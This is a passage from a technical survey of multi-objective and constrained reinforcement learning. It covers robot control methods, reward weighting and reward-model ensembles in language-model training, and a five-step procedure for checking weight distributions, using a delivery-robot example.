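$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \|\Delta\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{g}_i\cdot\Delta\theta \ \ge\ w_i e_i, \qquad J_{c_k} + \mathbf{h}_k\cdot\Delta\theta \ \le\ b_k$$

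Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the network's parameters, $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_k$ are the gradients of objective $i$ and cost $k$, and $e_i$ is the largest improvement a small step could make to objective $i$ alone. If the policy breaks a limit, the update ignores the objectives and only reduces the violation. The algorithm calculates a separate update for each weight setting, then trains one conditioned policy to imitate all the results.

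For finite tasks, Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version converges to a policy on the constrained Pareto front if some policy meets every limit with a margin. The theorem does not determine which point on the front corresponds to which weights.

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on a two-legged and a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands and save energy, with limits on balance, body height and foot timing. It met all three constraints on both robots, with the highest hypervolume and the lowest sparsity. On four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, it met every constraint and had the highest hypervolume, with the lowest sparsity on two of the four. LP3 broke a constraint on at least one of these tasks. When Kim and colleagues replaced CoMOGA's constraint handling with Lagrange multipliers, the constraint costs became unstable on the legged robots.

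*Safe and Balanced* (2024), a related method, also switches to reducing a cost that exceeds its limit before returning to the objectives. It reports a better balance of reward and safety than LP3 on simulated robots.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CoMOGA's trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the front, because no update may make any objective worse. Suppose the delivery robot starts by choosing Fast, Careful and Middling equally often, which earns 0.467 on both objectives. Updates can replace Middling with the other two, but neither return may fall below 0.467. Speed therefore ends between 0.467 and 0.533 whatever the weights, although the full front runs from 0 to 1. The owner has almost no choice, however wide the weight distribution is, even if there are no limits on those returns and every policy is safe.

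### How redrawing changes the guarantee

A limit on average cost is always defined for a particular way of drawing the weights. If the designer changes how the weights are drawn, the guarantee may no longer hold.

| When the agent draws weights | What the limit covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Once per episode, one limit for all draws together | The mixture of settings | A setting may break the limit whenever it comes up |
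| Once per episode, a limit for each setting | Each setting, held for a whole episode | Changing the weights during an episode |
| Every K steps, one limit for the whole process | The meta-policy with this K and this distribution | Holding one setting fixed, or using a different K |

Switching between reward weights that are each safe on their own can be unsafe. Suppose a robot keeps to the left side of a road under a setting that saves energy and to the right under one that saves time. It never has a collision under either setting, but each crossing carries a 10 per cent risk of one. If the setting is drawn once per episode, there are no collisions. If it is drawn 200 times, with both settings equally likely, the robot crosses about 100 times and has about 10 collisions. Al Ozaibi and colleagues make the general point that a policy's safety depends on the states it usually visits, and switching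 can lead to states that it rarely or never visited under either setting.

Their own method counts the collisions that switching causes. In this example, the meta-policy could learn to keep drawing weights that match the side the robot is already on. The opposite problem arises if an owner likes one setting and asks the robot to use it throughout. The meta-policy may have chosen that setting only in open space, so its training doesn't show that the setting is safe near obstacles.

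None of the rows in the table limits the cost of an individual episode, and neither does Li and colleagues' guarantee. In a simulated-car experiment in *Saute RL*, the PID method's safety cost averaged 13.7 during training, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of at least 48 and the worst hundredth at least 83. *Saute RL* proposes adding the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. With this method, the cost averaged 0.22 and 99 per cent of episodes had no cost, while the task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for PID. Al Ozaibi and colleagues' meta-policy does not observe how many collisions have already occurred, but a meta-policy that observed the remaining budget could narrow its range of weights after the first collision of an episode.

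### Preferences and limits that drift

The weights may also have to change during an episode because the user's preferences do. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) studies an agent that receives the user's current preferences and cost limit, either of which may be noisy, late or incomplete. Its distribution represents uncertainty about what the user wants, so it should narrow as evidence comes in, whereas a designer who uses entropy to maintain a spread wants to prevent that narrowing.

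BECON, the method, summarises recent states, actions, rewards, costs and signals in a probabilistic belief. From this it infers weights $\mathbf{w}^{\text{inf}}$ and combines them with the stated weights $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$:

$$\tilde{w}_i = (1-g_i)\,\hat{w}_i + g_i\, w_i^{\text{inf}}, \qquad g_i = g_{\max}\, e^{-u_i}$$

A final step moves the result to the nearest point on the weight simplex. The agent relies less on its own inference as the uncertainty $u_i$ grows. If the stated speed weight is 0.8, the inferred one is 0.4 and $g_{\max}$ is 0.5, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a combined weight of 0.68, and an uncertainty of 3 gives 0.79. BECON combines the stated and inferred cost limits in a similar way. A network then sets the Lagrange multiplier from the combined limit and the belief, so the penalty on a cost can vary with the context.

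Looking further back gives more evidence, but older evidence is more likely to be out of date. Under their assumptions, Bui and Huynh bound the error in the inferred weights by

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{L}} + \frac{(L+1)\,\rho}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $L$ is the length of the history, $\rho$ is the speed of the drift and $A$ depends on how informative the history is. The best length is proportional to $(A/\rho)^{2/3}$. If preferences drift eight times as fast, the agent should look back only a quarter as far.

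The constant $A$ hides the main difficulty. In Bui and Huynh's model, rewards and costs depend on the state and the action, not on what the user currently wants, so the only evidence about preferences is the stated signal, past and present. An agent can average out noise in that signal, but it cannot detect a change of mind that the signal never reflects. Bui and Huynh assume that the history is informative enough, and list this assumption among the method's limitations. User feedback, such as a correction or a complaint, would provide a different kind of evidence.

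With fixed preferences and limits, BECON had the highest feasible hypervolume and feasible utility on all nine continuous-control tasks. These scores count only solutions that meet the cost limit. Its lead in hypervolume over the next-best method averaged 98 per cent, mostly because of two tasks; the median lead was 36 per cent. Bui and Huynh compared BECON with four general multi-objective methods, but not with CoMOGA or LP3, which train for constraints directly. On one task, two of the four methods scored zero because none of their solutions met the limit.

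Another test let preferences and limits drift on eight of the tasks. BECON earned the highest weighted reward on each, beating the best rival by between 0.7 per cent (on the building task) and 32 per cent (on Humanoid). It never broke the cost limit, but the three rivals also had no violations in 21 of their 24 results and violation rates below 0.3 per cent in the other three. The limits were evidently easy to meet, so the test is better evidence of adapting to preferences than of safety.

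BECON limits the expected cost at each step rather than the total over an episode. A limit of two collisions in a 1,000-step episode averages 0.002 per step. Suppose an agent can't avoid a 5 per cent risk of collision on each of ten steps through a narrow gap. The expected total is half a collision, well within the episode limit, but each of those ten steps breaks a per-step limit of 0.002. A per-step limit does stop the agent from staying safe in open space and then using its whole allowance near an obstacle. Bui and Huynh note that covering a total budget would require adding the remaining budget to the state.

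## Several reward models in language-model training

The earlier sections mostly covered how to weight rewards that were taken as given. In language-model training the rewards themselves may also be wrong, because another model often produces them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the language model to score highly under the reward model, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. A developer who cares about helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and brevity may score each one separately, with a reward model or a fixed rule, and add up the scores.

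A sum of rewards can favour whichever reward is easiest to raise. A model can shorten almost any answer, whereas learning to solve harder problems takes longer. For example, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths with GDPO, which rescales each reward separately and adds the results. Its answers averaged 127 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 77 per cent were correct. Their own method, which treats correctness as a constraint, produced answers twice as long, and 89 per cent were correct.

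Most of the methods below build on group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Rownak and colleagues adapted for their truck. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and gives response $j$ the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where $R_j$ is its total reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. This division turns out to affect what the reward weights mean.

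### Moving the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the reward weights during training in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They are a different team from the one that studied convergence in constrained MDPs. Their main tests train the model Qwen3-8B on maths problems, with a reward of 0 or 1 each for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

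Their hypervolume-guided method keeps the developer's weights fixed. After each step, it measures how much the latest version of the model adds to the hypervolume of the earlier versions, and multiplies every reward in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \text{HV})$$

The factor is 0.5 if the latest version adds nothing, and it approaches 2 for a very large gain. It changes the size of the update but not the balance between objectives. Under standard GRPO it should have no effect, because doubling every reward also doubles the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Lu and colleagues still report gains with GRPO, such as 85.0 per cent accuracy instead of 83.2 under accuracy-focused weights, so differences of this size may be chance.

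The gradient-based method does move the weights. Let $\mathbf{g}_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$, the direction in which the model's parameters should change to improve it. The update is

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\, w_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta I_i}{\mu}\Big), \qquad I_i = \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \sum_k \mathbf{g}_k$$

where $\mu$ sets how strongly the method resists change and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large and if improving it also helps the others. Suppose that, along a single direction, the gradient is 2 for accuracy and −1 for brevity. The sum is 1, so $I$ is 2 for accuracy and −1 for brevity. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, equal weights become (0.57, 0.43) after one step, and (0.95, 0.05) after ten steps with the same gradients. An objective that conflicts with a stronger one therefore keeps losing weight.

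The derivation of this update uses entropy only as a penalty on how far the new weights move from the previous ones. If the weights have drifted to (0.95, 0.05), the penalty keeps the next weights close to those values. The method updates a single weight vector, and nothing pulls it back towards equal weights.

Lu and colleagues offer a different safeguard against collapse, a bound on the ratio of any two weights. If no gradient is longer than $C$ and the step sizes $\eta/\mu$ add up to at most $\ell$ over all of training, then with $K$ objectives

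$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} \ \le\ \frac{w_i^{(0)}}{w_j^{(0)}}\, e^{2KC^2\ell}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ are the starting weights. This rules out a weight of exactly zero, but not a very small one. With three objectives, equal starting weights and $C = \ell = 1$, the limit is about 403. That permits weights of (0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025), whose entropy is 0.03 out of a possible 1.10. The theorem also requires shrinking step sizes, whereas the tests on other models and datasets used a constant learning rate.

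In the main test with GRPO, the gradient-based method reached 83.6 per cent accuracy, with an average length of 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.98. Three sets of fixed weights reached 83.0 to 83.6 per cent accuracy, with average lengths of 831 to 861 tokens and clarity scores of at most 0.96. Each figure is an average over the non-dominated versions from training. With REINFORCE, an older algorithm, the gradient-based method reached 80.2 per cent accuracy and the fixed weights at most 76.4 per cent. PAMA, a method that Lu and colleagues had to reimplement, reached only about 36 per cent.

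The comparison is less impressive across experiments. For the gradient-based tests, Lu and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule, removed the KL penalty and effectively switched off clipping, for both their method and the fixed weights. Under the hypervolume tests' settings, fixed weights favouring conciseness and clarity had already reached 83.7 per cent, 650 tokens and 0.97.

The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. On two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy, and neither method helped much. Changing the weights can shift effort away from a reward the model has already mastered, but it can't remove a conflict between rewards.

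### Weighting each reward by its variation

The gradient-based method needs extra passes through the network for every objective. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use a cheaper signal. For each batch of responses, they calculate every reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, and set the weights in proportion:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_i/m_i}{\sum_k \sigma_k/m_k}$$

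where $\sigma_i$ and $m_i$ are the standard deviation and mean of reward $i$.

SAW assumes that a mastered reward varies little and that most of its remaining variation is noise. Suppose four responses score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a nearly mastered reward, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on one the model is just starting to learn. Only the first response makes progress on the new reward. But the totals are 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97, so GRPO gives the first response an advantage of 0 and the second 1.63. GDPO standardises each reward before adding them, but still scores the second response highest. SAW gives the new reward 99 per cent of the weight, which raises the first response's advantage to 1.73.

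SAW calculates one weight vector from scratch for each batch. It does not keep a distribution over weights or penalise loss of entropy, and in this example it concentrates the weights almost completely.

SAW can also shift weight away from a safety reward just because most responses already earn it. For a reward of 0 or 1 that responses earn with probability $p$, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If 99 per cent of responses are harmless and half are helpful, harmlessness gets 9 per cent of the weight. At 99.9 per cent harmless, it gets 3 per cent, even though the remaining harmful responses may be what the developer most wants to eliminate. A reward that only 1 per cent of responses earn gets 91 per cent of the weight when paired with one that half of them earn, even if the model has little prospect of improving on it. The developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities,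 but then has to choose those priorities.

On a benchmark of about 3,300 cases in which models call software tools, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 36.3 to 36.4 per cent for one with three billion. The gradient-based method reached 33.4 and 35.6 per cent. Chance could easily explain differences this small. SAW's advantage in speed is much clearer. It added under 3 per cent to the time of each training step, whereas the gradient-based method added 159 to 189 per cent.

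SAW also raised scores for summaries of Reddit posts from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. The same language model scored quality and conciseness in both training and the final test, so any bias in that model would also affect the final scores.

### Adding rewards or adding advantages

Girgis and colleagues' main finding is that adding the weighted rewards and then standardising the total can produce very different behaviour from standardising each reward and then adding the weighted advantages. They work with constraints and learned multipliers, but the finding also applies to fixed weights.

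They first tried both methods in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When they added the rewards first, a penalty weight of only 0.01 on lava reduced lava visits to nearly the minimum, about as much as far larger weights did. When they added advantages, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

This can happen because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Suppose all eight episodes in a group reach the goal and one of them crosses lava. The totals differ only by the lava penalty, so the division cancels the penalty's weight of 0.01. The lava episode gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as with a weight of 1. If the agent standardises the lava penalty first and then applies the weight, the advantage is −0.026.

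Girgis and colleagues express the distortion as an effective weight. Adding rewards first is equivalent to weighting the standardised reward $i$ by

$$\tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ are the standard deviations of reward $i$ and of the total within the group. Changing one weight changes $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, and therefore the effective weight of every other reward.

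This seems to contradict Rownak and colleagues, who found that standardising each objective first distorted the weights. Adding the rewards before standardising preserves the designer's exchange rate within a group, so a crossing always offsets the same fraction of a goal, but it can magnify minor differences between episodes. Standardising each reward first and then adding the advantages limits that magnification, but makes the exchange rate depend on how much each reward varies. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, but justify it on the grounds that training is more stable.

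The results mostly support them. With learned multipliers and a 1 per cent limit on lava, adding rewards drove violations close to zero early in training, although the multipliers were small. Adding advantages let the agent use the 1 per cent it was allowed, and results varied less between runs. In maths, adding advantages gave higher correctness at all three model sizes: 71 against 64 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters, 80 against 75 at three billion, and 89 against 73 at seven billion.

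On a driving benchmark, the overall score was 0.774 instead of 0.743 in recorded scenes, and 0.516 instead of 0.436 in harder synthetic ones. A version of PPO with multipliers scored lower in the recorded scenes (0.737) but higher in the synthetic ones (0.536). The target was to satisfy each constraint in 99 per cent of scenes, but with added advantages the car stayed within the drivable area in only 93 per cent of the recorded scenes and 83 per cent of the synthetic ones.

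Constrained GRPO adjusts one vector of multipliers, which a softmax normalises to sum to 1. The small entropy bonus in its grid experiments applied to actions, not to these weights.

### Weights over groups of people

The people who judge the responses may also disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model learns the average of different groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the judgements. In one of their examples, most people want positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. Training on a single reward model produced very positive reviews but ignored length. For groups with sufficiently distinctive preferences, they also prove a lower bound on how much worse the group fares than it would with a model trained for it alone. The bound is proportional to one minus the group's share, so, other things being equal,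 it is 1.8 times as large for a group with a 10 per cent share as for one with a 50 per cent share.

One approach is to learn a separate reward model for each group by alternately estimating which group each judgement came from and refitting the reward models. The language model is then trained to maximise the score of the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) explains that this amounts to using the weights that minimise the weighted sum of the groups' scores, as in max-min learning without an entropy term.

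*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It keeps one weight per group. At each step, it picks a group at random, draws one of its comparisons and multiplies the group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where the loss is high if the model disagrees with the group's judgement. It then rescales the weights and updates the model on that comparison, scaling the update by the group's weight. The method shares its initials with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) but is different.

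This is also a single weight vector that changes during training. As with the similar multiplier update from Le and colleagues, the implied entropy bonus fades as training goes on, so a group with inconsistent judgements can end up with most of the weight. If its members choose at random, a standard logistic loss averages at least 0.69 for any model. Against a second group with a steady loss of 0.4, and with $\eta = 0.1$, the random group has about 95 per cent of the weight after 100 updates to each.

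*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a lasting penalty with several reward models that are all meant to measure the same thing. An adversary reweights the models for each response, subject to a KL penalty for departing from their original weights. If the original weights are equal, the result is the soft minimum from max-min training, applied to the models' scores for a single response.

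Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and the other two give it 0. The average is 0.8. With a penalty of strength $\alpha = 1$, the adversary puts 40 per cent of the weight on the two models that gave 0, and the response scores 0.70. At $\alpha = 0.2$, those two models get 97 per cent of the weight and the score is 0.32.

Hahami and colleagues use this result to connect existing rules. Averaging the reward models corresponds to a very large $\alpha$, and taking the minimum corresponds to a very small one. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but can give far too low a score otherwise. For the response described above, at $\alpha = 0.05$, it gives −0.98, which is lower than the score from any of the ten models, while the exact value is 0.08.

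This adversary penalises lost entropy, but it chooses one weight vector per response instead of maintaining a distribution over weight vectors. It is also stronger than an adversary that must use the same weights for every response, just as the adversary in the delivery-robot example was stronger when it could wait for the coin to land. The paper is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence that the penalty improves a trained model.

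An earlier experiment suggests that the combination rule may matter little in ordinary use. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate preference models for principles such as factuality and toxicity and combined them in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum and a softened minimum. Human judges clearly preferred a model trained this way to one trained on a single preference model. But when GPT-4-Turbo compared small models trained with the different rules, Williams could not tell the differences from noise.

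### When the reward models are wrong

Whether spread weights protect against a flawed reward model depends on how the flaws are related. Suppose several reward models measure the same quality, and model $i$ scores a response as $R_i = r + b + e_i$. Here $r$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is the model's own error. Since the weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_i w_i R_i = r + b + \sum_i w_i e_i$$

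If the models' own errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the last term has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, which is smallest when the weights are equal. Four equal weights reduce the variance to a quarter of $\sigma^2$, while weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) only reduce it to about half. So spreading the weights does reduce the effect of the models' errors here, but a fixed vector of equal weights is enough. Drawing one of the four models at random for each response gives the same average score with more noise, as the identity for mean weights implies.

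The shared error $b$ comes through in full under any weights. The minimum and the soft minimum also rise by exactly $b$.

Training makes this worse because it selects for high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose a model picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses, and each reward model's total error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality on average.

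| Share of error variance common to all models | One reward model | Four, equal weights | Very many, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Half | 2.51 | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| All | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

Adding reward models eventually removes the overestimate if their errors are independent, but if the models share half their error variance, it falls by less than a third however many are added.

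The minimum behaves differently from the average when only some of the models share a flaw. Suppose a concise answer is worth 1.0 and a padded one 0.7. All three models score the concise answer correctly, but a flawed model adds 0.6 to the padded one.

| Flawed models | Average score, padded answer | Lowest score, padded answer | Average selects | Minimum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Concise | Concise |
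| 2 of 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | Padded | Concise |
| 3 of 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Padded | Padded |

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) states that taking the minimum prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the true reward. It also warns that the minimum can be too conservative. In the example, if one reward model wrongly gave the concise answer 0.6, taking the minimum would select the padded answer.

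When all three models share the flaw, they agree perfectly, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't catch it either. Equal weights provide no protection in this case, even though they have the highest possible entropy. A single check with a different source of error, such as a rule that counts words, would help more, provided the developer uses the minimum score or gives the check enough weight.

Reward models used together may share the same flaws. Hahami and colleagues note that some sets of reward models share most of one network and differ only in the final layer. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that groups of reward models can fail in the same ways. Williams's preference models all learned from the judgements of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so any systematic bias in that model could affect every principle.

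In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) maximise one objective and use multipliers to keep the others above set thresholds. Estimates from limited data may be too optimistic, so an adversary reweights the responses, within a KL limit, to produce a cautious estimate to compare with each threshold. This protects against sampling error, but if every judgement in the data favours padding, reweighting the responses won't reveal the bias.

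Combining reward models for different qualities gives less protection against errors in any one of them than combining several models that measure the same quality. If accuracy has a third of the weight and its reward model is flawed, the total includes only a third of the error, but also only a third of the true accuracy signal. A harmlessness score cannot correct the error.

Separate scores can still help when the flaw is in the weights. Williams fitted his weights to a dataset of human preferences, and the principle on sycophancy was the only one to receive a negative weight, because people tended to prefer the more sycophantic responses. A developer could reverse that by requiring every weight to be positive. Williams found that setting this weight to zero or above slightly lowered agreement with the human data, but suggested that the resulting model might be closer to what people actually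 want.

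## Checking that the spread is real, safe and worth its price

Whether a spread of weights helps depends on the task, the rewards and the limits, so a designer has to test it on each new system. The five steps below start with the weights and end with less demanding alternatives. They all use the example of the delivery robot, whose average care must be at least 0.8. Before each delivery, the robot draws a speed weight, with 20 per cent of the draws spread evenly above 0.5 and 80 per cent spread evenly below. It then makes the best choice for that weight.

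### Step 1: Put the weights on a common scale

Divide each weight vector by its sum, so that settings that differ only in scale count as the same. Then report the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Differential entropy is less useful because it depends on how the designer records the weights:

| The robot's speed weight, recorded as | Differential entropy | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|
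| A number from 0 to 1 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| A percentage | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Log-odds, ln(w/(1−w)) | 1.81 | 0.19 |

The KL divergence stays the same as long as the designer converts the uniform distribution in the same way.

Sorting $N$ samples into $B$ equal bins gives an estimate of the divergence that is too high by roughly $(B-1)/(2N)$. With 20 bins and 100 samples, the error is about 0.095, half of the robot's true divergence, but 1,000 samples reduce it to about 0.01. If the weights depend on the state, the divergence has to be calculated in each state and then averaged. Otherwise, a meta-policy that always uses a speed weight of 1 on empty streets and 0 on crowded ones would look varied in the pooled data, although its distribution has shrunk to a point in every state.

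The weights used in training also need checking, because they may differ from the ones the algorithm drew. Some algorithms use hindsight relabelling, which stores an episode as if the owner had asked for the trade-off the agent achieved. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) found that the usual rule could never put weight on saving energy in four movement tasks with an energy cost, because it sets negative returns to zero before converting them to weights. Between 86 and 100 per cent of the relabelled weights were either exactly equal or entirely on one objective.

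### Step 2: Measure whether behaviour follows the weights

One can test whether the spread is real by holding each weight setting fixed for whole episodes, using the same starting states for all settings, and comparing the results. For the robot, the weight fully determines the choice, so the mutual information between weights and actions equals the entropy of choosing Fast 20 per cent of the time, which is 0.50 nats.

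In a larger task, the designer can train a classifier to guess the weight setting from an episode's behaviour. For a finite list of settings,

$$I(\mathbf{w};\text{behaviour}) \ \ge\ H(\mathbf{w}) - \text{average log loss}$$

where the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true setting, measured on new episodes. Ten equally likely settings have an entropy of 2.30, so an average loss of 1.80 proves at least 0.50 nats of mutual information.

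Large differences in actions can still lead to similar outcomes, so the return vectors need measuring too. The variance of each return can be split into the part between weight settings and the part within a single setting. The robot's care has a variance of 0.16, all of it between settings. A robot that ignored its weights and chose Fast at random 20 per cent of the time would have the same variance, but all of it within settings.

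Neither measure shows whether the behaviour suits the weights. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the SURFACE team) proposes an ordering score for this, defined as the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The score would expose a robot that drives carefully whenever its owner wants speed. However, a perfect score is not always the right target. On evenly spaced weights, the delivery robot's correct behaviour has a rank correlation of only 0.87, because it switches once and is otherwise constant.

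Bonin and colleagues compared two measures of coverage. Each return vector is the best available on some share of the weight simplex, and effective coverage is the exponential of the entropy of those shares. This gives the effective number of trade-offs on offer. Abandoned preference mass also takes account of value. It is the share of weights for which the policy's utility is less than 90 per cent of a baseline's. If the robot always chose Fast, its effective coverage would fall from 2 to 1, and its abandoned preference mass would be 47 per cent.

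Relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task that Bonin and colleagues tried, even after they fixed the flaw with negative returns. The change in performance correlated at −0.73 with abandoned preference mass but only 0.40 with effective coverage. The stronger correlation is partly built in, because abandoned mass and performance come from the same returns. In one harmed case, the policy still produced varied trade-offs but had abandoned every weight setting. Blending one part achieved weights with three parts requested weights repaired 16 of the 19 cases.

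The 90 per cent rule works only for positive utilities. If the baseline earns −10, a policy that also earns −10 counts as having abandoned that setting, because −10 is below −9. With negative returns, the designer can instead use maximum utility loss, the largest difference, over all weights, between the best score in a reference set and the best score in the set under test. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023) includes this measure in its software.

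### How hypervolume can mislead

Felten and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which measures to prefer. Hypervolume is among the most common, and its reference point is typically an estimate of the worst possible return on each objective. For the robot, that is (0, 0), and it gives odd results:

| Available choices | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Expected utility, uniform weights |
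|---|---|---|---|
| Middling only | 0.16 | 1.96 | 0.40 |
| Fast and Careful | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Fast, Careful and Middling | 0.16 | 3.16 | 0.75 |
| All three, with mixtures allowed | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.75 |

Middling alone has a larger hypervolume than Fast and Careful together when the reference point is (0, 0), but a smaller one when it is (−1, −1). Mixtures, like Middling, raise hypervolume without helping an owner with a linear utility. They do help an owner who needs to meet the floor on care, but hypervolume doesn't show which mixtures meet it.

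Papers choose the reference point in different ways. *LEMUR* (2026) takes it from the benchmark, which makes methods comparable within a task but not across tasks. *APEX* (2026) uses the base model's performance before fine-tuning for its main results, and performance from early in fine-tuning to track later progress. Bonin and colleagues use the most useful safeguard, which is to report a difference in hypervolume only if it has the same sign under two reference points and two ways of normalising the returns.

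Even when hypervolume is computed properly, a policy can score well on it and still follow its weights poorly. On one allocation problem with 100 kinds of demand, Jiang, Wang and colleagues replaced a plain network with one that represents the problem as a graph. Hypervolume rose from 3.6 to 14.2 million, but the ordering score fell from 0.86 to 0.67. They also measured the share of a policy's solutions that none of its other solutions dominate. On three problems, the method with strong hypervolume had shares of 9 to 22 per cent. An owner who sets the weights once would usually get a solution that the same policy could improve on under other weights.

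### Step 3: Check the limits for each weighting and each episode

The robot's average care is 0.8, which meets its floor. But every weight above 0.5 gives no care, so one episode in five has none, and the average over the worst tenth of episodes is zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the owner judges the robot by its average outcome or by single outcomes, a distinction that Rădulescu and colleagues draw. The designer should settle this before looking at the results.

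Averaging across tasks can hide violations too. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, state that all the safe algorithms stayed within the cost limit on the tasks that restrict a robot's speed, but their detailed results include exceptions. One algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 0.98 times the limit over the six single-robot tasks, but its cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit. Ji and colleagues also report how often costs fell in a "Strongly Unsafe" range during training. The PID version of the multiplier entered this range less often than the ordinary one and earned similar rewards.

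Rare failures take many episodes to rule out. If none of $n$ episodes breaks a limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a weight setting fails less than 1 per cent of the time therefore takes about 300 clean episodes, or 9,000 for 30 settings. The estimate of average care is also noisy, with a standard error of 0.04 after 100 deliveries, so a robot with a true average of 0.8 will often appear to fall below the floor.

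The test should use the policy as the owner will run it, with the same redrawing schedule and randomness in its actions. That randomness can matter a lot, as it did for Rownak and colleagues' truck. The designer should also test the policy under conditions that differ from training. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides tasks with explicit constraints and repeatable disturbances to the controls, the sensor readings and the robot's mass properties.

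### Step 4: Measure the return lost

Compare the policy with two benchmarks, the best single weighting that meets every limit and the best mixture of weightings. Both can come from the tests in step 3. Suppose setting $k$ has an average main return $R_k$ and an average cost $C_{ik}$ for constraint $i$. The best mixture is the solution of a linear programme over the probabilities $q_k$:

$$\max_{q \ge 0}\ \sum_k q_k R_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k q_k C_{ik} \le b_i, \quad \sum_k q_k = 1$$

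Under the best single weighting that meets the floor, the robot chooses Careful and scores 0 for speed. With its spread of weights, it scores 0.2, the same as the best mixture, so the spread loses no speed. If it chose Fast for only 10 per cent of deliveries, it would still beat the best single weighting but would score 0.1 less than the best mixture.

Measuring the winning setting again on new episodes avoids the bias that comes from picking the highest estimate. If the estimates for 30 equally good settings each have a standard error of 0.04, the highest will be about 0.08 too high on average. Both benchmarks also depend on the behaviours that this policy has learned, so checking whether the whole set of behaviours is poor requires a comparison with a separately trained policy that uses ordinary multipliers.

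### Step 5: Vary the entropy strength and try simpler methods

It helps to train with several values of $\alpha$, including zero, and record the KL divergence, the mutual information, the violations and the return for each. For the robot, the results barely change. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the share of Fast is 20 per cent every time, although the multiplier settles at 1.14, 1.69 and 3.77. The floor on care determines how far the weights spread, and the entropy bonus only lets the multiplier settle. In a task with more freedom, a larger $\alpha$ will usually reduce the return. $\alpha$ is too large when raising it still spreads the weights but no longer increases the mutual information.

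The next step is to compare the learned distribution with two simpler methods. One fixes the weights and puts the same amount of entropy on actions. The other draws weights uniformly and rejects any setting that broke a limit in step 3.

| Method | KL of weights from uniform | Mutual information | Average care | Episodes without care | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distribution | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.2 |
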